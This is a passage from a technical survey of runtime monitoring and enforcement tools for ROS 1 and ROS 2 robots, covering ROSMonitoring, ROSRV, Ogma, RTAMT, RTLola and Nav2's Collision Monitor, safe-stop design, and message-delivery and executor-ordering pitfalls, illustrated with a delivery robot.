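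The tests ran three small programs on ROS 1, for the battery, the supervisor and the light, without flying a drone. Results were averaged over ten runs. Monitoring the service without ordering added a negligible delay to the call, while ordering delayed it substantially. The light's service was the quiet channel. It was called once at the start and not again until the charge fell to 40%, at the 60th battery message. At 25 messages a second, the earliest messages in the queues therefore waited more than two seconds. Every verdict was correct with ordering, while wrong verdicts were frequent in every run without it.

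Ghaffari Saadat and colleagues recommend ordering messages in safety-critical systems where time is not paramount. This excludes much of the important monitoring of the delivery robot, which can travel three metres along a pavement in two seconds. They propose limiting the wait, but acknowledge that a message arriving after the limit would again be out of order. Ordering is better suited to analysing recordings, because the verdict is not needed immediately.

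In 2024, the ROS 2 version of ROSMonitoring monitored services but did not reorder messages. Paltrinieri and Ferrando added support for actions in 2026 and tested it on ROS 2 Jazzy with a simulated wheeled robot with an arm. Perez and colleagues report that engineers also used ROSMonitoring to monitor autonomous grasping of a spacecraft motor nozzle for debris removal, but had to translate FRET's formulas by hand.

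### ROSRV and the ROS 1 master

An older tool, *ROSRV* (Huang, Erdogan and colleagues, 2014), intercepted messages without remapping. In ROS 1, a node subscribing to a topic requested the publisher's address from a central name server, the master. ROSRV ran its own program, RVMaster, at the network port nodes used to contact the master, and hid the real master with a firewall. When a subscriber requested a publisher's address, RVMaster returned the address of a monitor instead. The two nodes then communicated through the monitor, with no change to their code or launch files.

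The team ran ROSRV on a LandShark, a commercial unmanned ground vehicle with a paintball gun. The robot's software did not prevent it from shooting itself, so one monitor tracked the gun's angle and dropped the trigger message whenever the gun pointed at the vehicle. With more than ten nodes running, monitoring delayed messages by a few milliseconds. RVMaster could also refuse requests to the master, such as a command from an unauthorised computer to shut down a node, but it did not check services.

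This design does not work in ROS 2, which has no master to impersonate. Remapping replaces it, but covers only the nodes that an engineer has listed. If a developer adds a remote-control node to the delivery robot and forgets to remap it, the node publishes straight to `/cmd_vel`, and the motors obey commands that the monitor never receives. An engineer can easily find this mistake with the ROS 2 command `ros2 topic info --verbose`, which lists a topic's publishers.

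The drawback of ROSRV's complete coverage was that all its monitors ran in one process, which handled all monitored communication. Huang and colleagues expected this to become a bottleneck in larger systems.

### From a FRET sentence to a monitor node

ROSMonitoring requires the engineer to supply an oracle, whereas Perez and colleagues generate the monitor itself from a requirement written in FRETISH. Their example is a four-rotor drone. Strong wind makes its motors draw more current, and if this lasts too long, the battery may run out before the drone reaches its destination. Under the requirement, if the current has been above its threshold for 10 seconds while the wind was above its own threshold, the current must fall back to its threshold within 10 seconds.

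NASA's tool Ogma translates FRET's past-time formula for this sentence into Copilot, a stream language like RTLola, and the Copilot compiler translates that into C. The C code's `step()` function evaluates the property on the latest values and calls a handler if it finds a violation. The code always finishes in predictable time, which ROSRV's event handlers do not guarantee.

Ogma also generates the ROS 2 node that contains this function. The engineer supplies a file that links each variable to a topic, in this case `motor/current` and `windspeed`. When a message arrives on either topic, the node stores the new value and runs `step()`. If the property is violated, the node publishes an empty message on a topic reserved for that requirement, and a second node writes the violation to the robot's log. The monitor cannot block messages because they do not pass through it on the way to other nodes.

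The condition "for 10 seconds" becomes a count of ten time steps, and the node takes a step whenever a message arrives on any input. If the current arrives 50 times a second and the wind speed 10 times, ten steps take a sixth of a second instead of 10 seconds. The engineer therefore has to convert seconds into steps, and the conversion holds only while messages arrive at a steady rate. Perez and colleagues list evaluation on a fixed clock as future work.

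The monitor sends an empty message when it detects a violation and nothing otherwise, so a lack of messages can mean either that there is no violation or that the monitor is receiving no data. According to NASA's *Ogma* documentation, the tool creates no subscription for a variable missing from the engineer's file, and gives no warning. One misspelt name could therefore leave the delivery robot with a monitor that runs but never reports anything.

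The drone is a worked example, with no measurements from a robot. Ogma has been actively developed since then. *NASA's Ogma 1.6.0*, a February 2025 announcement, describes a ROS generator that accepts requirements from any JSON or XML file and can use an external program, such as a language model, to translate them. Ogma does not check these translations. The tool had reached version 1.13.0 by 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms' *hackage.haskell.org "ros" keyword*. NASA still calls the ROS support preliminary, and users must copy Copilot's C code into the generated package themselves.

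### Robustness values, aircraft and dashboards

In the ROS interface of RTAMT, the STL library by Yamaguchi and colleagues, annotations in the specification link variables to topics. The monitor node publishes a numeric robustness value, instead of an alarm, at a fixed rate. An operator can plot this value and notice at once if it stops arriving.

The monitor node keeps only the latest message from each topic and reuses it at every evaluation until a new one arrives, so its output can be out of date. If the delivery robot's localisation node fails while the robot is 20 centimetres off its path, the monitor will keep publishing a margin of 0.8 metres even if the robot drifts further. A second property that limits the age of the last position message would detect this failure.

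Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the interface in a simulation of Toyota's Human Support Robot, a wheeled machine with one arm. They wrote one property for the whole robot, which forbade collisions, and one each for perception, planning and control. They then made the planner produce wrong waypoints, and the robot hit a desk. The planner's robustness fell below zero before that of the whole robot, while perception and control kept satisfying their properties, which indicated that the planner was at fault. The perception property compared the robot's estimates with true positions from the simulator, which a robot on a pavement would not have. The interface handles only topics and uses the ROS 1 programming library, so it does not run on ROS 2 without changes.

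RTLola has had an interface for ROS 2 since 2025. *A ROS Adapter for RTLola*, by Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, describes an adapter that inspects the running robot, lists its topics and generates the subscriptions. The adapter copies the publisher's quality of service settings, which avoids the silent mismatch between "reliable" and "best effort", and stops with an error if the specification uses a stream that no topic supplies. The monitor can also offer a service, so another node can request a verdict and wait for the answer, but it does not intercept services between other nodes.

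The team flew the adapter on a six-rotor aircraft with a maximum take-off weight of 15.5 kilograms. A neural network searched camera images for people near the landing site, using mannequins as substitutes. For each detection, the network's node queried the monitor, which checked whether a laser scanner had also detected an object there within the last 200 milliseconds. In the published examples, the monitor confirmed two correct detections and rejected a false one. The flights show that the connection works on a real aircraft. Its effect on landing safety depends on how often the scanner misses a person, because the monitor would then reject a correct detection.

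The adapter ignores lists of variable length, and the standard ROS laser message stores its distances in such a list. To monitor obstacles around the delivery robot, an engineer would need to add a small node that publishes the nearest distance as a single number.

*ROMoSu* (Stadler and Vierhauser, 2023) focuses on reducing setup effort. Users choose topics and update rates in a graphical interface, and the framework forwards the data to an external program that checks the rules. One of the two authors created a configuration in less than three minutes, but a newcomer would probably take longer. Stadler and Vierhauser tested the framework on simulated and physical TurtleBot3 robots (small wheeled robots for research and teaching) and on a simulated arm. ROMoSu observes only topics and connects through the ROS 1 master.

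In the simulation with three TurtleBots, choosing two of five topics and lowering their rates cut traffic by 95%, from 4,205 messages to 190 in three minutes. ROMoSu's own processing took an average of 0.27 milliseconds per message. On the physical robots, however, messages took an average of 907 milliseconds to leave the framework, mainly because of the publishing intervals. Slow topics such as the firmware version raised this average, and position data moved much faster. Lower rates also provide less evidence. With only one position per second, the delivery robot could cross its limit and return between samples.

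### Choosing a tool for a ROS 2 robot

| Tool | What it observes | ROS 2 | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSMonitoring | Topics, services, actions | Yes, but ordering only on ROS 1 in 2024 | Example programs, simulated mobile arm |
| ROSRV | Topics, requests to the master | No | Physical ground vehicle |
| Ogma | Topics | Yes, preliminary | Worked example |
| RTAMT's ROS interface | Topics | No | Simulated service robot |
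| RTLola adapter | Topics, and requests sent to the monitor | Yes | Physical aircraft |
| ROMoSu | Topics | No | Simulated and physical TurtleBots, simulated arm |

Three monitoring tools are candidates for a delivery robot that runs ROS 2 Jazzy. Only ROSMonitoring can intercept messages, so it is the natural choice if the monitor has to block commands. If the monitor only has to warn an operator about drift, the RTLola adapter is easier to connect and has been used on a real aircraft in flight. Ogma makes the most sense for a team that already writes its requirements in FRET.

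None of these trials lasted long enough to show how a monitor behaves over months of deliveries, and only some of the tools report a faulty connection. Stadler and Vierhauser tested their monitor by inserting false values into the data and counting the violations it reported. An engineer can easily run the same test on a delivery robot by raising its wheels off the ground, publishing a position 1.2 metres from the path and checking whether the alarm arrives. If it does not, the cause may be a misspelt variable, a missing subscription or an incompatible setting.

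## Blocking, cancelling and stopping after a violation

A monitor can raise an alarm and leave the robot's behavior unchanged, or it can change what the robot does in response to a verdict, which is called enforcement. Nav2, the ROS 2 navigation software, has a separate node for each, as its *Collision Monitor* page explains. The Collision Detector publishes a message when something enters a zone around the robot, which a developer can use to flash a light or sound an alarm. The Collision Monitor uses the same kind of zones but slows or stops the robot.

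### From a log entry to a recovery

The possible responses to a violation differ in how much they interfere with the robot.

| Response | On the delivery robot | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The monitor logs "1.2 m from path" | Everything |
| Warn | An operator receives an alert | Everything, until the operator acts |
| Reject a command | The motors never receive a command of 1.7 m/s | The goal, and the next command 50 ms later |
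| Cancel a goal | The navigation software gives up "drive to number 14" | Any other goals |
| Slow down | Speed falls to 0.3 m/s | The delivery |
| Stop | The wheels come to rest | Often the goal, so the robot may set off again |
| Start a recovery | The robot drives back to the middle of the pavement | A new movement with its own risks |

*Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, a documentation page for the open-source drone autopilot PX4, lists PX4's responses to faults in order of severity: warn, hold position, return home, land, stop the motors, terminate the flight. If two faults call for different responses, PX4 carries out the more severe one. For most faults, PX4 first holds position for a set time so that the pilot can notice the problem and take over.

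*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, divides recovery into reaching a safe state, restoring the conditions for the task, and resuming the task. If the delivery robot's localisation node fails and the robot stops at the kerb, restarting the node repairs the software, but the robot still has to drive back to its path before it can continue the delivery. If a van is parked across the whole pavement, the robot may be safe but have no way to reach number 14.

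### Why dropping a message may not stop the robot

Suppose the navigation server sends the robot's position as feedback to the client, the node that requested the delivery. A monitor detects from one of these messages that the robot is 1.2 metres off its path, and blocks the message. The client doesn't receive that position update, but the robot keeps driving.

A ROS 2 action uses two topics and three services. The topics only carry information from the server to its clients, so blocking them does not affect the robot's movement. Blocking a message on one of the services causes other problems. If the monitor discards a goal request, the client waits for a reply that never comes. If it discards the server's acceptance, the robot starts moving without the client knowing. The ROS 2 design article *Actions* (Biggs, Perron and Loretz, 2019) warns of the same outcome when the network loses the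 reply, and recommends delivery settings that guarantee it arrives.

To end a running goal, somebody has to send a cancellation request with the goal's identifier. The server can reject the request. If the server accepts it, the goal enters a "cancelling" state, in which the server may still do clean-up work before the goal ends.

Paltrinieri and Ferrando built these rules into their extension of ROSMonitoring. In filter mode, the extension's response depends on which step of the action violated the property.

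| Violating step | Response of the monitor | What happens to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Client requests a goal | Replies "not accepted" without calling the server | It never starts |
| Server accepts a goal | Requests cancellation, then replies "not accepted" | It ends if the server agrees |
| Server publishes feedback or status | Requests cancellation and withholds the message | It ends if the server agrees |
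| Client asks for the result | Replies "status unknown" without calling the server | It continues |
| Server returns the result | Replaces the result with "aborted" | It has already finished |
| Client requests cancellation | Replies "rejected" without calling the server | It continues |
| Server answers a cancellation | Repeats the cancellation request and replies "rejected" | It ends if the server agrees |

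Rejecting the initial request is the most dependable of these responses, because nothing has moved yet. Once the server has accepted a goal, the monitor depends on the server to cancel it. The monitor waits for the cancellation call to finish and then reports "not accepted" to the client. If the server rejected the cancellation, that report would be wrong, and the robot would still be on its way to number 14.

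Replacing a result also needs care. If a robot delivers its parcel but breaks a rule in the last metre, the client receives "aborted", and a dispatch program that automatically repeats aborted deliveries would send the robot out again.

### A mobile arm with and without the monitor

Paltrinieri and Ferrando tried the extension on a simulated Husky A200, a wheeled base, with a Kinova arm and gripper. Nav2 drove the base, and MoveIt 2, a standard ROS package for planning arm movements, controlled the arm. Nav2 doesn't check whether the arm is folded, and MoveIt 2 doesn't check whether the base is moving, so a rule about both needs a component that observes both. The monitor did this without changes to either package.

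The oracle enforced three rules:

- The robot may start driving only if its arm is in one of two compact poses, "stowed" or "carry".
- While the robot is driving, it must reject new arm movements.
- While the robot is driving, it must reject new requests to open the gripper.

The second and third rules depend on whether the robot is driving. The monitor treats the robot as driving from when Nav2 accepts a goal until Nav2 reports that the same goal has ended. To do this, the monitor must follow the goal's identifier across several channels.

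In the first scenario, the robot folded its arm and began a five-metre drive. A script then sent a request to unfold the arm. Without the monitor, the arm unfolded while the base was moving. When the monitor was running, the arm's controller never received the request, and the robot continued to its destination. After the drive, the monitor allowed the same arm movement again.

In the second scenario, the robot picked up a box and set off with the arm in the "carry" pose. After two metres, the script sent the gripper a command to open. The unmonitored robot dropped the box, while the monitored robot kept hold of it and drove on.

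These runs show that the monitor can reject one goal without disturbing another, but they test only the case in the first row of the table above. No run violated the first rule, and Paltrinieri and Ferrando leave cancellation, late feedback and server failures to future experiments.

The rules also leave a gap. If the arm begins to unfold a fraction of a second before the driving request arrives, its joints may still be close enough to the stowed pose to satisfy the first rule. The second rule applies only to new arm movements, so the robot would drive with its arm unfolding. A fourth rule that forbids driving while any arm goal is active would close this gap. Paltrinieri and Ferrando point out that even this rule would not stop the base from driving when the gripper has finished its grasp and is holding a fixed handle.

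### What action monitoring costs

Paltrinieri and Ferrando ran the benchmark on a desktop computer, using an action that calculates Fibonacci numbers. The server publishes the growing sequence as feedback and returns the complete sequence as the result. They varied the number of client–server pairs from 1 to 20, the goals per pair from 1 to 20, and the sequence length from 2 to 20. This gave 7,600 conditions, and they ran each five times with the monitor and five times without.

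Monitored runs took a median of 6.52 times as long as unmonitored ones. In the largest condition, 400 goals took 8.8 seconds with the monitor and 0.9 seconds without it. With a single client–server pair, the monitor added about 5 to 8 milliseconds per action, and this delay stayed much the same however many goals the client sent.

The ratio is so high because the test actions do almost nothing. In the largest condition, an unmonitored goal took about 2 milliseconds and the monitor added about 20. The same delay would lengthen a two-minute delivery by less than 0.02%.

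The 5 to 8 milliseconds don't apply directly to a delivery either, because a navigation server publishes feedback for the whole journey and the monitor sends every message to the oracle. Across all conditions, the median overhead per action rose from 5.45 milliseconds for sequences of two numbers to 16.80 for sequences of twenty. Longer sequences produce more and larger feedback messages, and the benchmark does not separate these two effects.

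An engineer who wants to stop a robot needs to know how long a single dangerous request or cancellation waits for its verdict, but the benchmark measured only total times. Its client waited for each goal's result before sending the next goal, so even with 20 pairs there was never more than one active goal. On a real robot, several goals may run at once. All messages of one monitor share a single connection to the oracle, which handles them one after another. A cancellation could therefore wait behind feedback from an unrelated goal, and this delay has not been measured.

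Two other choices make the results look better than they might on a robot. The oracle approved every message without evaluating a property, which would have taken additional time. Paltrinieri and Ferrando also report medians, because some unmonitored runs were unusually slow. Medians are suitable for estimating typical overhead, but they don't show the slowest runs, in which a robot may brake too late to avoid hitting someone.

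### When stopping is dangerous

A standstill, which engineers often treat as the safe state, is usually safe for a delivery robot on an empty pavement but not for a drone in flight. PX4's documentation warns that the kill switch, which stops all motors, makes the aircraft fall. A drone can instead hover, return or land, depending on what still works. If a drone loses its position estimate during an autonomous flight, PX4 tries to return home, lands if it cannot, and descends as a last resort.

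A robot also needs room to stop. PX4's ordinary geofence, a virtual boundary, triggers only after the drone has crossed it. PX4's development version adds an inner boundary, which should be at least the stopping distance *v*²/(2*a*) inside the outer one, where *v* is the speed and *a* the deceleration. The same calculation applies to the delivery robot, which needs 56 centimetres to stop if it brakes at 2 m/s² from its full speed of 1.5 m/s. If it is heading 30 degrees off course, it moves 28 centimetres sideways while braking, so a monitor that orders a stop at |*e*| = 1 m leaves it 1.28 metres from its path. To keep the robot within 1 metre at this angle, the monitor has to order the stop at 72 centimetres, or earlier if it takes time to reach a verdict.

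A robot that stops on a road can block other traffic or be hit by it. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of automated vehicles that stopped in the wrong place. In one case from 2025, a food delivery robot hesitated while crossing a road and held up a fire engine on its way to an emergency. In another, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time and blocked the narrow streets of a San Francisco neighbourhood. In January 2026, a delivery robot in Miami stood on a railway crossing for about 15 minutes until a train destroyed it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1440* (2026). Nobody was injured. The company blamed a hardware failure, so no monitor had ordered this stop, but a monitor that halts the robot wherever a fault occurs could also leave it on a crossing.

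Even on a pavement, a stop can hurt someone who is too close to react. In September 2025, a Serve Robotics robot repeatedly moved into the path of Mark Chaney, who was riding a mobility scooter in West Hollywood, and then braked. Chaney, who was accelerating to get around it, hit it. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the robot had sensed a pedestrian nearby and come to a full stop, "which is considered its fail-safe state".

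Moving off again is risky too. *Automated vehicles* (2026) notes that a vehicle that has stood still for some time may confuse surrounding traffic when it starts to move. So an engineer has to decide in advance where the delivery robot may stop. On a crossing, continuing slowly to the nearest kerb is a better response to most faults than stopping, if the way is clear. This can conflict with other requirements. If one rule requires the robot to stay still while its position is unknown, and another requires it to leave every crossing within ten seconds, the robot cannot satisfy both when localisation fails halfway across and does not recover.

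*Physical AI* describes the three kinds of stop in the machinery standard IEC 60204-1. Category 0 removes power immediately, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power, and category 2 brings it to a controlled stop but leaves the power on. An arm that needs its motors to hold up a heavy box may drop it after a category 0 or category 1 stop, unless brakes or a locking gripper hold the load. A category 2 stop lets the motors keep holding the box, but it is of little use if the motors or their control software have failed.

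The same stop can be safe for a walking robot at one moment and dangerous at the next. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, call a state stoppable if a predefined stopping routine would, with at least a chosen probability, bring the robot to a stable stance without a fall or forbidden collision. They simulated the routine from many states and trained a neural network to predict the outcome. Their monitor triggers the routine as soon as the predicted probability drops below the threshold, while a safe stop is still likely. They also deployed it on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid. The network can be wrong, and the most dangerous error is to classify a state as stoppable when it is not.

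### If the monitor crashes or answers late

The effect of a crash depends on which messages pass through the monitor. If a filter between the controller and the motors crashes, velocity commands no longer reach the motors, and many robots then stop by themselves. ROS's *diff_drive_controller*, a standard component for robots that steer like the delivery robot, stops the robot when commands cease. The ROS parameter list gives a default time-out of 0.5 seconds, so at full speed the delivery robot covers 75 centimetres before it begins to brake. A motor node without such a time-out might keep executing the last command it received.

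If the action monitor crashes, by contrast, the robot keeps driving, because Nav2 has already accepted the goal and sends its velocity commands by another route. The client's cancellation requests go through the monitor, so they no longer reach Nav2. The operator can't cancel the delivery in the normal way and needs a separate means of stopping the robot.

A second processor can take action if the first one crashes. ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration* describes this arrangement in another open-source autopilot, where a smaller processor terminates the flight if the main one stops communicating, for example because the flight software has crashed. Depending on the settings, termination can mean deliberately crashing the aircraft, so it suits only flights where losing the aircraft is better than letting it fly on uncontrolled.

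Late verdicts can be as harmful as missing ones. If the delivery robot's controller issues a command every 50 milliseconds and each verdict takes 60 milliseconds, the queue keeps growing. After ten seconds, the motors receive commands that are about 1.7 seconds old, and the robot may have travelled 2.5 metres since the controller issued them. Keeping only the newest command in the queue prevents this build-up, but some commands never reach the motors.

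The monitor also needs a rule for when no verdict arrives in time. Blocking a request to start driving is sensible, since the robot just stays where it is. A command to stop or a request to cancel should normally go through without a verdict.

### Nav2's Collision Monitor

Many of these decisions are already settings in the Collision Monitor. Developers define zones around the robot, and Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node* page lists four behaviours for them. A stop zone halts the robot until the obstacle is gone. A slowdown zone reduces the robot's speed, by default to half, and a limit zone caps it, by default at 0.5 m/s. The fourth behaviour, "approach", estimates the time until a collision and slows the robot to keep it above a minimum, two seconds by default. If several zones trigger at once, the strictest response applies.

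Nav2 gives typical processing times of 4 to 5 milliseconds for a laser scan with 360 readings, and up to about 20 milliseconds for a cloud of 24,000 points from a depth camera.

The protection the Collision Monitor provides depends on its settings. By default, a zone triggers only when it contains at least four readings, so one stray reading does not halt the robot. But if the delivery robot's scanner takes one reading per degree, neighbouring readings are 1.4 centimetres apart at a distance of 0.8 metres. At that distance, a signpost three centimetres wide produces only two or three readings, too few to trigger the zone. The Collision Monitor also stops the robot if sensor data stop arriving, but by default only after two seconds, during which the robot travels three metres at full speed. The example configuration in the documentation shortens this delay to 0.2 seconds for the laser scanner,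 which reduces the distance to 30 centimetres.

The Collision Monitor applies fixed calculations to recent sensor data and the current command. Unlike a formally specified monitor, it does not check a property or give a verdict on a trace. It cannot express the rule that forbids opening the gripper during a drive, because that rule depends on the state of a goal.

Unlike a runtime monitor, the Collision Monitor does not check whether the robot slows down in time. The earlier obstacle rule required the robot to slow to 0.1 m/s within half a second when an obstacle came nearer than 0.8 metres. With the default "approach" behaviour, the robot may still travel at 0.4 m/s at that distance, which could break the rule. A limit zone with a radius of 0.8 metres and a cap of 0.1 m/s comes closer to enforcing the rule, but the Collision Monitor changes only the commanded speed. If the robot slides on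 wet leaves and is still moving at 0.5 m/s half a second later, a runtime monitor that reads the measured speed can report the violation.

According to Nav2, the Collision Monitor runs on an ordinary processor and provides no hard real-time safety certification, so it does not replace certified emergency-stop hardware. Other nodes can switch it off during operation through a service, which is useful when the robot has to drive into a docking station that would otherwise trigger a zone. If it stays off, the robot leaves for its next delivery without this protection. A runtime monitor could check that the Collision Monitor is on whenever the robot is moving outside the docking area.

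## Difficulties reported for ROS 2 systems

Caldas and colleagues give the broadest account of what makes monitoring and field testing difficult in their 2024 guidelines for ROS developers and quality assurance teams. They searched three databases of scientific papers, got 262 results and selected 27 relevant studies. They also downloaded 1,088 public repositories of ROS code and searched them for working examples. From this material they derived 20 guidelines, such as "Isolate components for testing".

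Caldas and colleagues surveyed practitioners about 20 guidelines by sending 1,032 emails and posting on the ROS forum. They received 55 answers, 33 from developers and 22 from members of quality assurance teams. Respondents rated whether each guideline was useful, clear and applicable to ROS systems they had worked on. For 17 guidelines, agreement was statistically significant on all three criteria. The other three had significant support as useful and clear, but not as applicable. The researchers asked 15 of the respondents who had disagreed for their reasons, and ten replied.

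Some respondents saw no need to identify security and privacy constraints, because academic projects rarely handle sensitive data or because they could keep the robot off the internet. Others thought that generating tests and monitors automatically was not worth the effort in small projects, because someone has to build the models first. Respondents also objected to the work involved in runtime models such as digital twins, which are detailed simulations of a particular robot and its surroundings. One expert, who was developing a robot that looks for cracks in tunnels, reported that a sufficiently detailed simulation ran at less than 0.3 times real speed, even on a very good computer.

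The three guidelines may still be useful despite these results. Developers and testers answered separate questionnaires, so at most 33 people rated any one guideline, and a small sample can miss real support. The privacy objection is also weaker for a delivery robot with a camera on a public street than for a robot in a university laboratory. A more serious limitation is that the study's selection criteria did not separate ROS 1 from ROS 2, so the study can't show which difficulties are specific to ROS 2.

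The mapping study by Chur and colleagues covers more papers in less depth. Of its 247 papers on robot testing, 59 deal with the test environment, including 43 on simulation and 13 on real-world testing. Only seven deal with integration tests, which check whether components work together. The team found none that explicitly addressed load testing, which measures how a system copes as its workload rises. These figures count research papers and don't measure how robot companies test their systems.

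The lack of load testing matters because ROS 2 software can behave differently on a busy computer. In *ROBO-SWE*, Haratian, Ansari and colleagues (2026) collected real bug reports from robotics projects, with the developers' fixes and tests, to evaluate AI coding agents. When they graded 14 tasks at a time on 12 processor cores, the developers' fixes failed the tests for 15 ROS 2 tasks. Eleven of those 15 passed when the computer was lightly loaded.

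### What is specific to ROS 2

Most of the difficulties affect any robot with several programs, but the design of ROS 2 gives some of them a particular form.

| Difficulty | On any robot | Specific to ROS 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or late messages | Wireless links drop out | Publisher and subscriber each choose delivery settings |
| Unexpected order | Data from different sources take different times to arrive | The executor's rules, which differ between releases |
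| Jumping clocks | Computers correct their clocks during operation | Little |
| Hidden state | Components reveal only part of what they compute | Managed life cycles reveal a little more |
| Overhead | Monitoring takes computing time | Every extra subscriber adds network traffic |
| Weak security | Intruders may read or forge data | Messages are unencrypted by default |
| Several computers | No computer has the complete trace | Little |

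### Messages that arrive late or not at all

ROS 2 usually sends messages through the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a standard for exchanging data between programs. A subscriber set to reliable delivery does not connect to a best-effort publisher, while a best-effort subscriber connects to a reliable publisher but can still lose data.

*A Numerically-Robust ROS 2 Port of iG-LIO* (2026) describes such a case in software that estimates a robot's motion from a laser scanner and an inertial sensor. The data source offered reliable delivery, but the ROS 2 port requested best effort with a queue of five messages. DDS accepted the request and used best effort. While the node was busy, inertial measurements went missing or arrived out of order, which was one of two causes of invalid numbers and crashes. The developers switched to reliable delivery and a queue of 2,000 messages. They also made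 the node reject any time step that was zero, negative or longer than half a second. ROS 1 had no such delivery settings, so directly translating working ROS 1 code can introduce this fault.

The delivery robot's monitor could fail in the same way. Suppose its queue holds up to five positions, and the monitor receives 20 per second and pauses for 0.4 seconds to write a log file. Eight positions arrive during the pause, and the queue discards the first three. If the robot was more than one metre from its path only at those three positions, the monitor reports no violation.

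With reliable delivery, the publisher keeps a copy of each message and regularly sends out the number of the latest one. A subscriber that has missed a message requests it again, as *Probabilistic Latency Analysis of the Data Distribution Service in ROS 2* (2025) explains. This works well until the network is overloaded, when each repeated message adds traffic, causing more losses and more repeats. *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (2026) cites experiments on a lossy wireless network in which delays and losses grew exponentially as the number of nodes increased, until communication collapsed.

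Short interruptions can also disrupt communication after the connection returns. In *Optimizing ROS 2 Communication for Wireless Robotic Systems* (2025), a wireless link failed for ten seconds while a node was sending 231-kilobyte messages 30 times a second. DDS stored the undelivered messages and released them all at once when the link returned. With the default limit of 400 stored messages, reception fell to as low as five messages a second and stayed poor for a long time. The paper recommends storing fewer messages, but some messages from the interruption are then permanently lost.

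Both ways of storing messages can cause problems for a monitor at the depot that receives the delivery robot's position over a mobile network. If the publisher stores everything, then after a ten-second interruption the monitor has to work through 200 old positions first, and the robot may already be 15 metres further along the pavement. If the publisher stores only the latest few, a violation during the interruption may be missing from the trace. Best effort is not always faster in practice. *Modeling and Validation of Quality of Control for Edge-Offloaded Collaborative Navigation* (2026) tested best effort and reliable delivery with robots that relied on a nearby server to move as a group, and more messages missed their deadlines with best effort.

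Some conflicts between QoS settings can be found before the robot runs, and *Dependency Chain Analysis of ROS 2 DDS QoS Policies* (2025) works towards checking for them statically. But a static check can't predict how busy the network will be. During operation, the monitor can recognise old data from the timestamp in each message and detect an interruption by checking the age of the latest position, but neither method recovers lost data.

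Even if the monitor receives every message, the robot's own nodes may miss some. Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *ros2probe* that each subscriber gets its own copy of a message, so the network can drop the controller's copy and deliver the monitor's. They found that the two sets of losses were statistically independent. If the controller and the monitor each lose 10% of messages, the monitor still receives about 90% of the messages that the controller misses. Suppose the delivery robot's controller misses three positions in a row and steers off course, while the monitor records all three. An engineer who studies the recording could easily blame the steering algorithm, when in fact the controller never received the data.

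The ros2probe tool avoids this by reading network packets as they pass, without subscribing. In its developers' tests, the losses it reported matched the subscriber's exactly. However, it works only with DDS systems that use a particular network protocol, and not with Zenoh, a newer alternative to DDS in ROS 2. Because it reads network traffic, it also can't observe messages that stay inside one process. It measures and records communication, so checking a property still requires a separate monitor.

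### Callbacks that run in an unexpected order

A monitor can receive every message and still process them in the wrong order. In ROS 2, a callback is a function that a node runs in response to an event, such as a message arriving or a timer expiring. A component called the executor decides which callback runs next.

*A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the default executor in releases from Foxy to Iron, which include Humble. The executor first collects all callbacks that are ready. It then runs timers, subscriptions and services, in that order, and runs the callbacks within each type in the order the developer created them. It never interrupts a callback, and it collects new ones only after finishing the set. Each callback can appear only once in a set, even if several messages are waiting for it.

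Suppose the delivery robot runs Humble and its monitor checks "always (controller active → |*e*| ≤ 1 m)". A maintenance script deactivates the controller and, 20 milliseconds later, resets the localisation node, which then publishes a position 1.2 metres from the path. If the controller's status message and the position message both arrive while the monitor is busy, the executor runs the position callback first because the developer created that subscription first. The monitor still has the controller recorded as active, so it reports a false violation.

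Swapping the two subscriptions can instead make the monitor miss a real violation. If the robot strays 1.2 metres and the controller is deactivated 20 milliseconds later, the monitor may process the deactivation first.

A slow callback can also make a monitor lose messages and process others late. Suppose another callback in the monitor writes to a memory card, so that each round takes 80 milliseconds, while positions arrive every 50 milliseconds. The executor handles only one position per round. With a queue of ten, the monitor soon loses three of every eight positions, and the rest are about half a second old when it processes them. At full speed, the robot travels 75 centimetres in that time.

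Timers can also skip ticks. If a callback blocks the executor for 200 milliseconds, a 50-millisecond timer may run once instead of four times. A monitor that counts ten ticks as half a second would then wait 0.65 seconds. Under the half-second obstacle rule, it would accept a robot that took 0.6 seconds to slow down. Measuring elapsed time instead of counting ticks avoids this error.

Relying on a particular callback order is also risky because the rules change between releases. In Dashing, an early release, timers did not have to wait for the next round. In Jazzy, developers have started to replace the fixed order with first come, first served, and Casini and colleagues are unsure whether future releases will keep this. A multi-threaded executor can run callbacks in parallel, but the survey describes configurations in which a low-priority callback may wait indefinitely.

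Timestamps are the most direct remedy for messages that arrive in the wrong order. A monitor can hold messages back briefly and sort them, as ROSMonitoring 2.0 does, but it then has to wait for its least active channel. ROS 2 also provides message filters. One, the Time Sequencer, discards any message older than the last one received. This keeps the trace in order, but the discarded message could be the only evidence of a violation. Other filters wait for messages from several topics with matching or similar times, which adds delay. According to Casini and colleagues, LatestTime, a filter that always uses the latest data, has a design flaw that can make the delay unlimited in some situations.

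### Calculating the longest delay

A monitor meant to prevent a violation has to respond in time, and a few fast test runs cannot show that it always will. Timing analysis calculates an upper limit on the delay between an event, such as a laser reading, and the robot's reaction. Its inputs are the longest time each callback can take, the greatest number of events that can arrive in any period, and the least processor time the executor will receive. The analysis then searches for the combination that gives the longest delay.

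Timing analysis would help to set the delivery robot's warning threshold. The 72-centimetre threshold for ordering a stop, at full speed and 30 degrees off course, leaves no time for processing. If the analysis shows that the order can take up to 0.1 seconds to reach the motors, the robot may drift another 7.5 centimetres, and the threshold has to fall to about 64 centimetres.

The method can also improve a design. Casini and colleagues report that one team used it to configure the software of an autonomous racing car. The team's choices included which nodes shared an executor and how often timers ran. This reduced the calculated limit by up to 50.2% and the longest measured delay by 19.8%.

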